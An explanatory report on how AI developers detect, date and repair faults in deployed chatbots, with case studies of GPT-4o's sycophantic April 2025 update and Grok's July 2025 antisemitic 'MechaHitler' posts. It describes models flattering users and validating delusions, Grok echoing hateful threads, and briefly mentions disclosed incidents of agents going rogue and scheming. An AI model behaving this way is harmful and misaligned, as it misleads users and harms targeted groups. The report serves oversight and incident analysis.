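# How long AI developers take to notice that a deployed model is misbehaving

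## How a released AI model changes, and who can notice

Developers keep changing AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions and replace the software that runs it, often under the same product name. Some of these changes make the product worse or harmful. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users. In August and September of that year, bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude's answers. Other faults are present from release but go unnoticed until a particular user or task triggers them.

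Developers notice some faults within minutes and others only after months. The delay depends a good deal on which part of the product has gone wrong and who can see the fault.

### The parts of a chatbot

The central part of a released model is its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it continues a given text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company sets them. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. Then it has the model write responses, scores them against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. These two steps are called post-training. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new post-training, and ChatGPT's users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

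The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's first message. It supplies facts such as the current date and encourages certain ways of answering. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates this text in its Claude apps, but the updates do not apply to the API, the interface that other companies' programs use to send requests directly to the model. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and in a customer's program. A developer can change the system prompt without training the model. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", according to its *Model release notes*.

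The system prompt is part of the harness, the software around a model that includes its standing instructions, memory handling and tools. In a coding assistant, the harness controls how much earlier reasoning stays in the conversation and how long the model works on a problem before answering. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding assistant, from high to medium, but the model names, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, stayed the same. The company later described the change in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

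The serving software underneath runs the model on the chips and picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimizations, according to a company statement in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A bug in the code for one kind of chip can therefore affect only some of the customers using a model at a given moment. Operators also choose the numerical precision of the stored weights, and lowering it (quantization) saves memory but can change the answers. Many also filter requests and replies. Microsoft's Azure cloud filters content by default for its GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API lacks that filtering, so the same model can respond differently on the two services.

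That last example comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examined how nine AI developers disclose changes to models already in use. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names through their APIs. Most also offer aliases, which are convenience names that the developer can point at a newer model at any time. The alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI likewise changed the model behind its alias "chat-latest" on 6 August and again on 7 October 2026. Customers who want stability can usually request a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, but the only snapshot that OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists for "chat-latest" is "chat-latest" itself.

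Only two of the nine developers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. None of the seven that offer both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running. No developer gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering them is the one described in its published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall used a single rater and worked from public documents and ordinary API access, so their counts measure what outsiders can learn. Developers may well keep exact internal records, but a customer who thinks the answers got worse on a particular day usually cannot find out whether anything changed that day.

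### Checks before a change goes out

Developers test changes before release, most commonly with an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each task has defined inputs and a standard for success, each attempt is a trial, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the result. Some evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, and start with low scores. Others, called regression evaluations, check whether it can still do what it used to. A model should pass these nearly every time, so a drop in the score suggests that something is broken.

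An evaluation is easy to repeat and puts no user at risk, so engineers can run it on every change. But it covers only the tasks somebody thought to write. Scores also vary between runs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). An evaluation can also miss problems that users see, because a test that calls the model through the API skips the app's system prompt, and a test on one kind of chip misses bugs specific to another.

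Safety evaluations test for dangerous output, and in red teaming people attack the model to provoke it. As of May 2025, OpenAI could stop a launch over its safety evaluations, but these focused on harm by malicious users. The company tracked made-up facts and deception mainly to follow overall progress. A model that passes such tests may still treat an ordinary, well-meaning user badly.

Expert hands-on testing fills part of that gap. Experienced staff spend time talking with the new model and judge whether its behaviour feels right, which OpenAI staff informally call "vibe checks". These testers can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for, but they are few and see few conversations. There is also no set threshold at which their sense that something is off must stop a launch. Developers can easily overrule them when the scores look good, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

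In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small number of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or product usage. This is the first check to involve real use. Both groups are active at the same time, so a busy week or a news event affects them equally. Anthropic warns that a result can take days or weeks to become statistically reliable. Even with more users, the ratings measure what people like. They miss harm to anyone outside the conversation, and a harmful answer that pleases its reader counts in favour of the new version.

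Releasing a change to a small group first, and then to everyone in steps, limits the damage if the other checks have failed. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. Whether a small release reveals a fault depends on the affected share, the fraction of requests that the fault touches. If 1% of users get a new version and the fault spoils one in every thousand of their requests, it affects one request in 100,000 across the whole service, or ten a day if a million requests come in. Ten bad answers are too few to notice in the overall figures, so someone has to look at the small group separately, using a measure that the fault changes.

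Anthropic compares the set of checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where a fault that slips through a hole in one slice is stopped by the next. The comparison is fair as long as the checks miss different faults. For example, a fault that appears only after an hour's pause in a long session may get past evaluations, testers and a small release, because none of them lasts that long.

### An error and a bad answer

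Once a change is live, the developer relies first on monitors, which automatically check live traffic and raise an alarm when a measure departs from normal. Engineers developed most of the standard monitors for ordinary websites, where the server usually labels a failure. Under HTTP, the protocol of the web, a server returns a status code with each response, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal failure.

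Outright failures are easy to count. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a monitor that Microsoft engineers set to raise a high-severity alert when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services had failed over the past 60 minutes. If half the calls start failing, the alert goes off within minutes and identifies the service at fault.

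A monitor that counts failed requests records a success when a model returns a fluent paragraph that contains a false date or encourages a user's delusion, because the text still arrives on time with code 200. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, treats a 200 response with wrong content as an error and warns that only end-to-end tests, which send a request as a user would and inspect the response, can detect it. Monitors can also miss failures in the software that passes messages to the model. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use language models, describes a program that drops one of the user's messages before it reaches the model. The model answers without that message and makes up the missing information, while the monitoring tools show 100% success.

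Language models can turn the first kind of failure into the second. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that collected information and sent its owner digests. A logging bug stored an error page where news should have been. The model used the error text to write an industry analysis about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no alarm went off.

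A developer can monitor the content of a model's replies by sending the live service a question with a known answer every few minutes, or by having a second model grade a sample of replies. But known answers are scarce outside subjects like arithmetic and code, and graders need regular comparison with human judgement. A quality regression, a change after which a product gives worse answers without failing outright, can therefore continue while every dashboard looks normal. Among the high-severity incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services that Chen and colleagues analysed, 14.5% involved invalid output with no error returned: 10.7% were low-quality responses, and 3.8% were filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. The true share is probably higher, because an incident is recorded only after somebody notices it.

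### Who notices afterwards

When monitors miss a fault, people have to find it. Chen and colleagues compared incidents across Microsoft's cloud between June 2020 and February 2024 and found that engineers and customers reported 38.3% of those in generative-AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap arose because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring has had time to improve since the study. The AI monitors also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 11.0% against 3.8% elsewhere. Google warns that engineers who get too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them.

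People played an even larger role in Wu's study, where a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, after delays of 13 hours to 60 days. The study covers 22 incidents in one man's assistant and includes only failures that his automatic checks missed for a time. It therefore gives evidence about who finds the failures that automatic checks miss, but not about how many the checks miss.

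The developer's own staff are well placed to notice problems, since they use the product daily and know whom to tell, but their version may differ slightly from the public one. After Claude Code's quality declined, Anthropic said it would have more of its employees use the exact public version, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

Customers far outnumber testers and use a model in ways no tester would think of. Anthropic describes their feedback as sparse, self-selected and tilted towards severe problems, and observes that users rarely explain why something failed. Even so, in its September status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credited "detailed community reports" with helping it isolate Claude's serving bugs. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls restrict when engineers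 may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. These controls protect customers but often prevent engineers from examining the faulty exchange, so a report may not give them enough to work with.

Outside researchers can test a model systematically, and some do so well enough to detect a change the developer has not announced. Developers vary in how much they welcome this testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on openness, including whether they have rewards for reporting flaws, a disclosure policy and a "safe harbor", a promise not to penalize research done in good faith. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they might discourage benchmarking.

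Journalists mostly report what customers and researchers tell them, and bring it to a wider audience. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code's heavy users were cancelling subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had already published its own account by then, so the article documented customers' anger, but the company did not learn of a fault from it.

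Third parties, who may be harmed by a model they have never used, have the hardest time reporting that harm to the developer. They include the owner of a website that an AI agent has broken into, or someone a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists data on impacts and incidents as one of three kinds of information used in monitoring after release, along with data on how customers build the model into products and how people use those products. Third parties have no thumbs-down button to press, so they must notice the harm, work out that an AI system caused it, find out whose system it was, and then reach somebody at the company who will believe them.

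## How to date an incident from first fault to repair

Developers' accounts of their own incidents start the clock at different points. OpenAI opens its account of the flattering GPT-4o update with 25 April 2025, the day the rollout finished, though it had begun the day before. To compare incidents, one has to fix the same five dates for each:

- Onset is the moment the faulty behaviour first reached real users or real systems.
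- First signal is the earliest evidence of the fault that the developer could have seen, whether or not anyone acted on it.
- Awareness is the moment someone at the developer with responsibility for the product judged that something was really wrong.
- Acknowledgement is the developer's first public statement that the fault is real.
- Repair is the moment the faulty behaviour stopped for all affected users.

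The detection lag runs from onset to awareness, and the acknowledgement lag runs from awareness to acknowledgement. The fault's duration is the time from onset to repair.

### What evidence fixes each date

The best evidence of onset is a deployment record, such as a dated release note or the developer's statement of when it shipped a change. Without one, the oldest dated example of the faulty output gives the latest possible onset. The faulty code may be much older than the onset. In one of Claude's 2025 serving bugs, a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 happened to hide a flaw in the software that translates code for Google's chips. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the bugs, dates the removal of the workaround to 26 August 2025, so the onset falls in late August even though the flaw is older.

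The first signal might be a complaint, a support ticket, a jump on an error graph or a tester's note. Outsiders usually see only the public complaints, so the developer may have had evidence earlier than outsiders can show.

Acknowledgement is the easiest date to find because public statements carry a timestamp, but a statement counts only if the company accepts that the problem is real. A company that posts a notice headed "Elevated errors" has accepted this, even if the text says only that it is investigating. If it has only promised to look into reports that a model has got worse, it has not yet acknowledged a problem.

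Companies often announce a fix before it has reached everyone, which makes it easy to date the repair too early. On its status page, Anthropic gave 4 September 2025 as the end of a bug that degraded some Sonnet 4 requests by sending them to the wrong servers. McAllister dates the corrected routing code to 4 September and the end of its rollout to 18 September. By the definition above, the repair date is 18 September, so the fault lasted 44 days instead of 30.

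The evidence of when a company noticed a fault is normally in its internal records. Google's *Example Postmortem* shows how precisely an internal log can date that moment, using a fictional outage. Errors begin at 14:54, and an automatic alert reaches the engineer on duty at 14:55. The engineer starts investigating at 14:58, finds that servers are crashing at a very high rate, and declares an incident at 15:01. The detection lag is therefore between four minutes, when the investigation starts, and seven, when the incident is declared. Outsiders rarely have such a log and must work from public notices.

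### The Claude outage of 16 June 2026

On 16 June 2026, around 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a page on Anthropic's status site, gives the start as 17:23 UTC and shows the first notice at 17:29. Anthropic announced a fix at 18:00 but reported continuing errors at 18:15, and requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at an average rate of 10% until 19:20. The company declared the incident over at 19:32.

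Onset is 17:23, acknowledgement is 17:29 and repair is 19:20, an hour and 57 minutes after onset. The 18:00 fix does not count as repair because it did not end the errors for everyone. Anthropic did not publish when the first signal appeared or when it became aware of the errors, but somebody must have judged them real before posting about them. The detection lag is therefore between zero and six minutes, and the acknowledgement lag is the rest of the six minutes between onset and acknowledgement.

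The start time of the errors has to come from the company's closing summary. Pingoru's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a copy of the same notices on an outage-tracking site, lists the start as 17:29, when the first notice appeared. Treating the first notice as the start would make the lag zero for every outage.

Claude had three more outages in the next two days. One appears in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and the other two in Pingoru's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026) and *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026). All times are in UTC, so the errors of 17 June began on the evening of the 16th in California.

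| Outage | Errors began | First notice | Gap | Errors ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 June, many models | 17:23 | 17:29 | 6 min | 19:20 |
| 16 June, Opus 4.8 | 19:41 | 19:59 | 18 min | 19:53 |
| 17 June, Opus 4.8 | 04:59 | 05:08 | 9 min | 05:41 |
| 18 June, claude.ai | 06:55 | 07:41 | 46 min | 07:40 |

The gaps are upper limits on the detection lag, and some are loose. In its first notice on 18 June, Anthropic said it had already identified the cause, so its engineers had known of the fault for some part of those 46 minutes. The second outage of 16 June began on the same model only nine minutes after Anthropic declared the first one over. If the two had a common cause, the first repair did not hold and the repair time should move to 19:53. Anthropic listed them separately and gave no cause for either.

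Sometimes outsiders cannot calculate the gap from the first fault. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) collects the notices of 27 November 2026. The company wrote at 10:34 that it was investigating errors and, in the same minute, that it had found the cause. It announced a fix at 10:40 but did not say when the errors began.

Six minutes is nonetheless a useful standard, because the outage was easy to notice. Around one request in ten failed outright, well above the 4% at which the Microsoft monitor described earlier raises its alarm. Monitors count such failures easily, and nobody had to argue about whether they were failures. A drop in the quality of answers has none of these advantages. The GPT-4o update started reaching ChatGPT's users on Thursday 24 April 2025, and OpenAI wrote that the problem was clear "by Sunday", about three days later. That is roughly 700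 times as long as the June outage took, and the true ratio is if anything higher, because the six minutes include the time Anthropic took to post a notice.

### Putting limits on awareness

OpenAI's "by Sunday" is unusual, because most developers do not say when they became convinced of a fault. In those cases, the date must fall between the first signal and the first step the company would take only if it believed the fault was real, usually an internal investigation of that fault or the start of a repair.

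The GPT-4o case can be used to check the method. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so even without its statement an outsider could have inferred that the company knew of the problem by Sunday. The date OpenAI published for when it became aware falls within that limit.

The range is much wider for Claude's routing bug, which began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic corrected the routing code on 4 September, and on 9 September it wrote that it had opened an incident "last week". The detection lag is therefore somewhere between zero and 30 days. McAllister adds that complaints jumped on 29 August and that the company did not immediately connect them with a change it had made that day. Anthropic is thus unlikely to have known of the bug before 29 August, which suggests a lag of 24 to 30 days, but this is an inference.

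Taking the midpoint of such a range can be misleading. For the routing bug, the midpoint of the full range would be 20 August, but no published evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic suspected a fault that day. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the time from infection to symptoms, because they seldom know exactly when a patient was infected. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns that substituting midpoints can bias the result and recommends methods that use the whole interval.

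Simple statistics can still be calculated when detection lags are ranges. The four June outages have lags of at most 6, 9, 18 and 46 minutes, so their median lies between 0 and 13.5 minutes. Two incidents can be ranked only if their ranges do not overlap. The strict limits for Claude's routing bug (0 to 30 days) include the lag for GPT-4o's flattery (about 3 days), so ranking the routing bug as slower to detect depends on accepting the inference from the August complaints.

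Regulators also accept approximate dates. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to report when a serious incident started and ended, or their best approximations, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. (The law has its own meanings of awareness, which set the deadlines for reporting.)

### Hard cases

A customer's complaint that Claude has become forgetful is a first signal once an employee reads it. It counts as awareness only if that employee is responsible for the product and concludes that the customer is right. Even an investigation may not count as awareness. Anthropic began looking into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback and could not reproduce the problems. Because the company was still checking whether there was a fault, the repair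 date is the safer upper limit for when it became aware. Each change also needs its own timeline, because two of the three changes that Anthropic eventually blamed went out on 26 March and 16 April, after the investigation began.

In the GPT-4o incident, the first signal came before the onset. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because test scores and user ratings looked good. This does not count as awareness, because those responsible considered the concern and overruled it, so the detection lag still starts when users received the model. How much the testers had noticed is debatable. Some were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery, although OpenAI later judged that they had been "hinting at something important".

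The same case has an awkward onset. OpenAI had already given the model to a small group of users in an A/B test, on dates it did not publish. Strictly, the onset was then, and three days is the minimum. It is usually more practical to count from general release and mention the earlier test. (The onset of Grok's antisemitic posts is also in dispute.)

When a fault starts small and then grows, the record should include both the date it began and the date it grew. Claude's routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests on 5 August. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic among its servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. The onset is still 5 August, because users had been getting worse answers for more than three weeks before the jump. But the fault was small for 24 of the 30 days before the routing fix, and without the date of the jump, Anthropic would look equally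 slow throughout.

A deliberate change is harder still to date, because the developer knows about it from the start and does not think it is a fault. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and explained the decision in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default. It restored the higher default on 7 April and later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The onset is 4 March, and awareness is when the company changed its mind, at some point in the following 34 days. The message inside the product does not count as acknowledgement, because it admitted no fault. If a developer never changes its mind, there is no awareness date, and the entry should record that users and developer disagree. These cases are best kept apart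 from bugs when calculating averages, because the delay comes from a difference of opinion rather than a failure to see what happened.

### The incidents missing from the list

Even perfect dates would not show how long discovery usually takes, because outsiders can date only an unusual sample of incidents. Faults that nobody discovered are missing from it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get the record to a person who reports it. The report must then reach the database and be judged within scope. If four in five incidents got through each filter, only about 26% would get through all six (0.8⁶).

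Incident databases record some kinds of incident much more readily than others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and prompts a company statement is likely to enter a database, while slow and diffuse harm is not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that its method favours acute and alarming events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Developers are also likely to hear about conspicuous faults quickly, so typical lags calculated from these collections will probably be too short.

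The databases are also a poor source of dates, because articles about an incident may appear months or years after it. The OECD's AI incident monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may record later coverage of the same incident as a new event.

Searching beyond the news helps only partly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on the social network X for cases of AI systems scheming. It cautions that many users never report odd behaviour and that confidentiality may prevent professionals from sharing transcripts. Only developers' internal monitoring data could show how much is missing, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse records that developers keep to themselves.

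Recent incidents bring a further bias, which statisticians call right truncation. The sample contains only incidents that have already been discovered, so short delays are overrepresented, as Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate from early in the COVID-19 pandemic of the average time from infection to symptoms, which rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction for this bias.

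Suppose two faults in deployed models begin on the first day of every month, and developers notice one after a week and the other after 26 weeks. The true average lag is 13.5 weeks. In mid-December, an observer knows of all twelve quick cases from that year but only the six slow ones that began between January and June, so the average lag of the known cases is about 9.3 weeks. Every known fault that began since July was noticed after one week, so the observer might conclude that developers had become much better at noticing.

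OpenAI's recent disclosures suggest that the problem is real. The company published its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and disclosed four more incidents the next month. OpenAI rated two of those four critical and did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), so a list drawn up in September would have lacked both.

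The simplest remedy is to leave out the most recent months when comparing periods. Incidents that are known but still ongoing can be included with a minimum duration. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), a study of how long faults survive in the Linux operating system, does this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts faults still present at the end of the study as lasting at least until then. Faults already present at the start were harder to handle, and different ways of treating them changed the result by up to about a year. Methods like Kaplan–Meier cannot include faults that nobody has found.

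Computer security has long used a similar measure called dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's investigations, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11. That figure omits intruders nobody noticed.

Finally, most of the dates come from the developer, which has an interest in a short detection lag and usually holds the only complete records. Sources that agree may not be independent. Pingoru's pages, for example, repeat Anthropic's notices. Developers also choose which incidents to describe. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). Outsiders can test a developer's dates by looking for screenshots,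 complaints or saved transcripts from before the stated onset. One authentic example shows that the fault began earlier, but finding none does not confirm the developer's date, particularly when the fault affected few users.

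## GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, praised Hitler. In both cases users shared the chatbot's worst replies almost at once, and the company later published a timeline. OpenAI's timeline is credible for the update it withdrew, but users had complained of flattery before that update. xAI's is harder to accept, because Grok had posted antisemitic replies days before the change that xAI blames.

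### Why GPT-4o's tests looked good

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. OpenAI reported afterwards that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could reward flattery because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

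Changes that are harmless on their own can combine to reward flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. User ratings start with no weight, and two engineers each propose giving them a fifth of the total. With either change alone, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, but with both, user ratings carry two fifths of the weight and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

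OpenAI's fixed tests covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests it ran before a launch tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet reached the launch process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times investigation cited here, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

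Users encountered the flattery in the A/B test and liked it. Four employees told the Times that people preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on user ratings, so the test was poorly suited to exposing a model that had learned to please raters. OpenAI conceded in its first formal statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

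The expert testers came closest to stopping the launch, but accounts differ on how clearly they had identified the problem. In OpenAI's account, they sensed only that something was off. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI wrote its account within days, but had a reason to make the warning sound vague. The employees spoke months later, after the fault was widely known. If they remember correctly, OpenAI staff had identified the fault as sycophancy before launch.

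### When the flattery began and ended

OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, from Thursday 24 April, when the flattery began, to Sunday 27 April, when the company noticed the problem. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so the repair was complete on Tuesday 29 April, about five days after the flattery began.

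The Sunday fix suggests that the training was only part of the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the old prompt, which an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT. The prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the system message at launch had "unintended behavior effects". Willison's post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it removed that line. The post also reproduces a reply in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

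OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted that GPT-4o was too flattering before the date on which OpenAI says it became convinced of the problem. On Friday 25 April, a user on X complained that the model had felt like a yes-man lately, and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By 26 April, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) had quoted him as saying that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively.

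The fairest entry for the detection lag is one to three days. If Altman's Friday reply counts as acknowledgement, it also shows awareness, and the lag is about one day. But agreeing that a model flatters too much is a milder judgement than deciding that its release was a mistake, and OpenAI kept the update running through the weekend, which supports a lag of about three days. The acknowledgement lag is less than a day on either reading, since Altman posted about the problem again on the Sunday.

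That Sunday post also makes the onset uncertain. In it, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, and OpenAI had released an earlier update on 27 March. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* attributes the fawning to the March update. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) is dated 21 April, three days before HH began reaching users. Counting from 27 March, the detection lag is 29 to 31 days.

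The repair date is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to the late-March version, known internally as GG, because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of the two versions that Altman had just called too sycophantic. In August, OpenAI replaced it as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. HH's flattery therefore lasted about five days, but a milder form may have lasted more than four months. The complaints do not show how much more flattering GG was than the version before it, so 27 March is a possible start date and 24 April is when the fault clearly grew.

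OpenAI's staff sensed the problem before any general user had the update. After launch, the public evidence came from users, who complained right away. OpenAI mentions "internal signals" without saying what they were, and describes no automatic alarm. Its first statement ends by thanking "everyone who's spoken up about this". At the time, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child-exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. Those emails are probably the first signal of the wider problem, though they do not show which version of the model the writers had used.

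### xAI's explanation of Grok's posts

Anyone on X can tag Grok and get a public reply, so strangers can see its faults immediately. On 8 July 2025 it replied to an account with a Jewish surname with "every damn time", a meme phrase that insinuates a pattern among Jews. Asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

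xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of it. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company changed "an upstream code path", meaning software that does its work before the model writes a reply. The change brought back old instructions that xAI had retired. The underlying model was not at fault, xAI wrote.

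xAI found the harmful instructions through ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the bad behaviour stops. One line it identified described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another directed Grok to understand the tone of a post and "Reflect that in your response", and a third directed it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

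xAI concluded that these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused, and strengthened any leanings that users had already drawn out of it. Any hateful reply from Grok also became part of the thread, which may help explain the speed of the outburst. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, members of Congress complained that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

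xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM Pacific on 8 July. That is 16 hours and 13 minutes after the code change, which agrees with the 16 hours in its statement. The company wrote that it "observed undesired responses" that morning and immediately began investigating. If "morning" means 6 AM to noon, the detection lag is 7 to 13 hours, and the bot kept posting for another three to nine hours after xAI had noticed.

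xAI and Grok share an account, so dating the company's acknowledgement takes some care. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) records two messages from that afternoon. At about 3 PM Pacific, Grok called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". At about 4 PM, the account announced that "we are aware of recent posts made by Grok" and that xAI had taken action. The 3 PM reply is weak evidence of what xAI thought, because the chatbot writes nearly everything posted under its name and a model has no special knowledge of its own faults. The 4 PM message appears to be from the company itself. Counting from that morning, the acknowledgement lag is roughly 4 to 10 hours, and xAI admitted the fault only after it had shut off the bot.

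### Whether Grok's fault started earlier

Many critics blame an instruction that xAI deliberately added to Grok's public system prompt. It told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* says the lines were added at 7:01 PM Eastern on Sunday 6 July. NPR reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from this update and that xAI removed the first instruction on Tuesday. The removal shows that xAI suspected the line, or at least wanted it gone, during the crisis. It does not prove that the line was the cause, since engineers in a hurry often undo every recent change.

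xAI also had a credibility problem, having blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok brought up "white genocide" unprompted in May.

The evidence on the cause is mixed. *No Grok No*, a commentary from 9 July, includes reports that the private version of Grok, which people use in its own tab, behaved normally. These reports support xAI's claim that the underlying model was sound, but they don't show whether the retired code or the Sunday instruction was to blame, because either could have affected only the public bot. The commentary also doubts that one line about political incorrectness could have produced such replies. It quotes an observer, Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a larger prompt change two days earlier that had removed warnings to be cautious about posts on X. It also suggests that xAI may have retrained the model, but xAI's later statement contradicts this.

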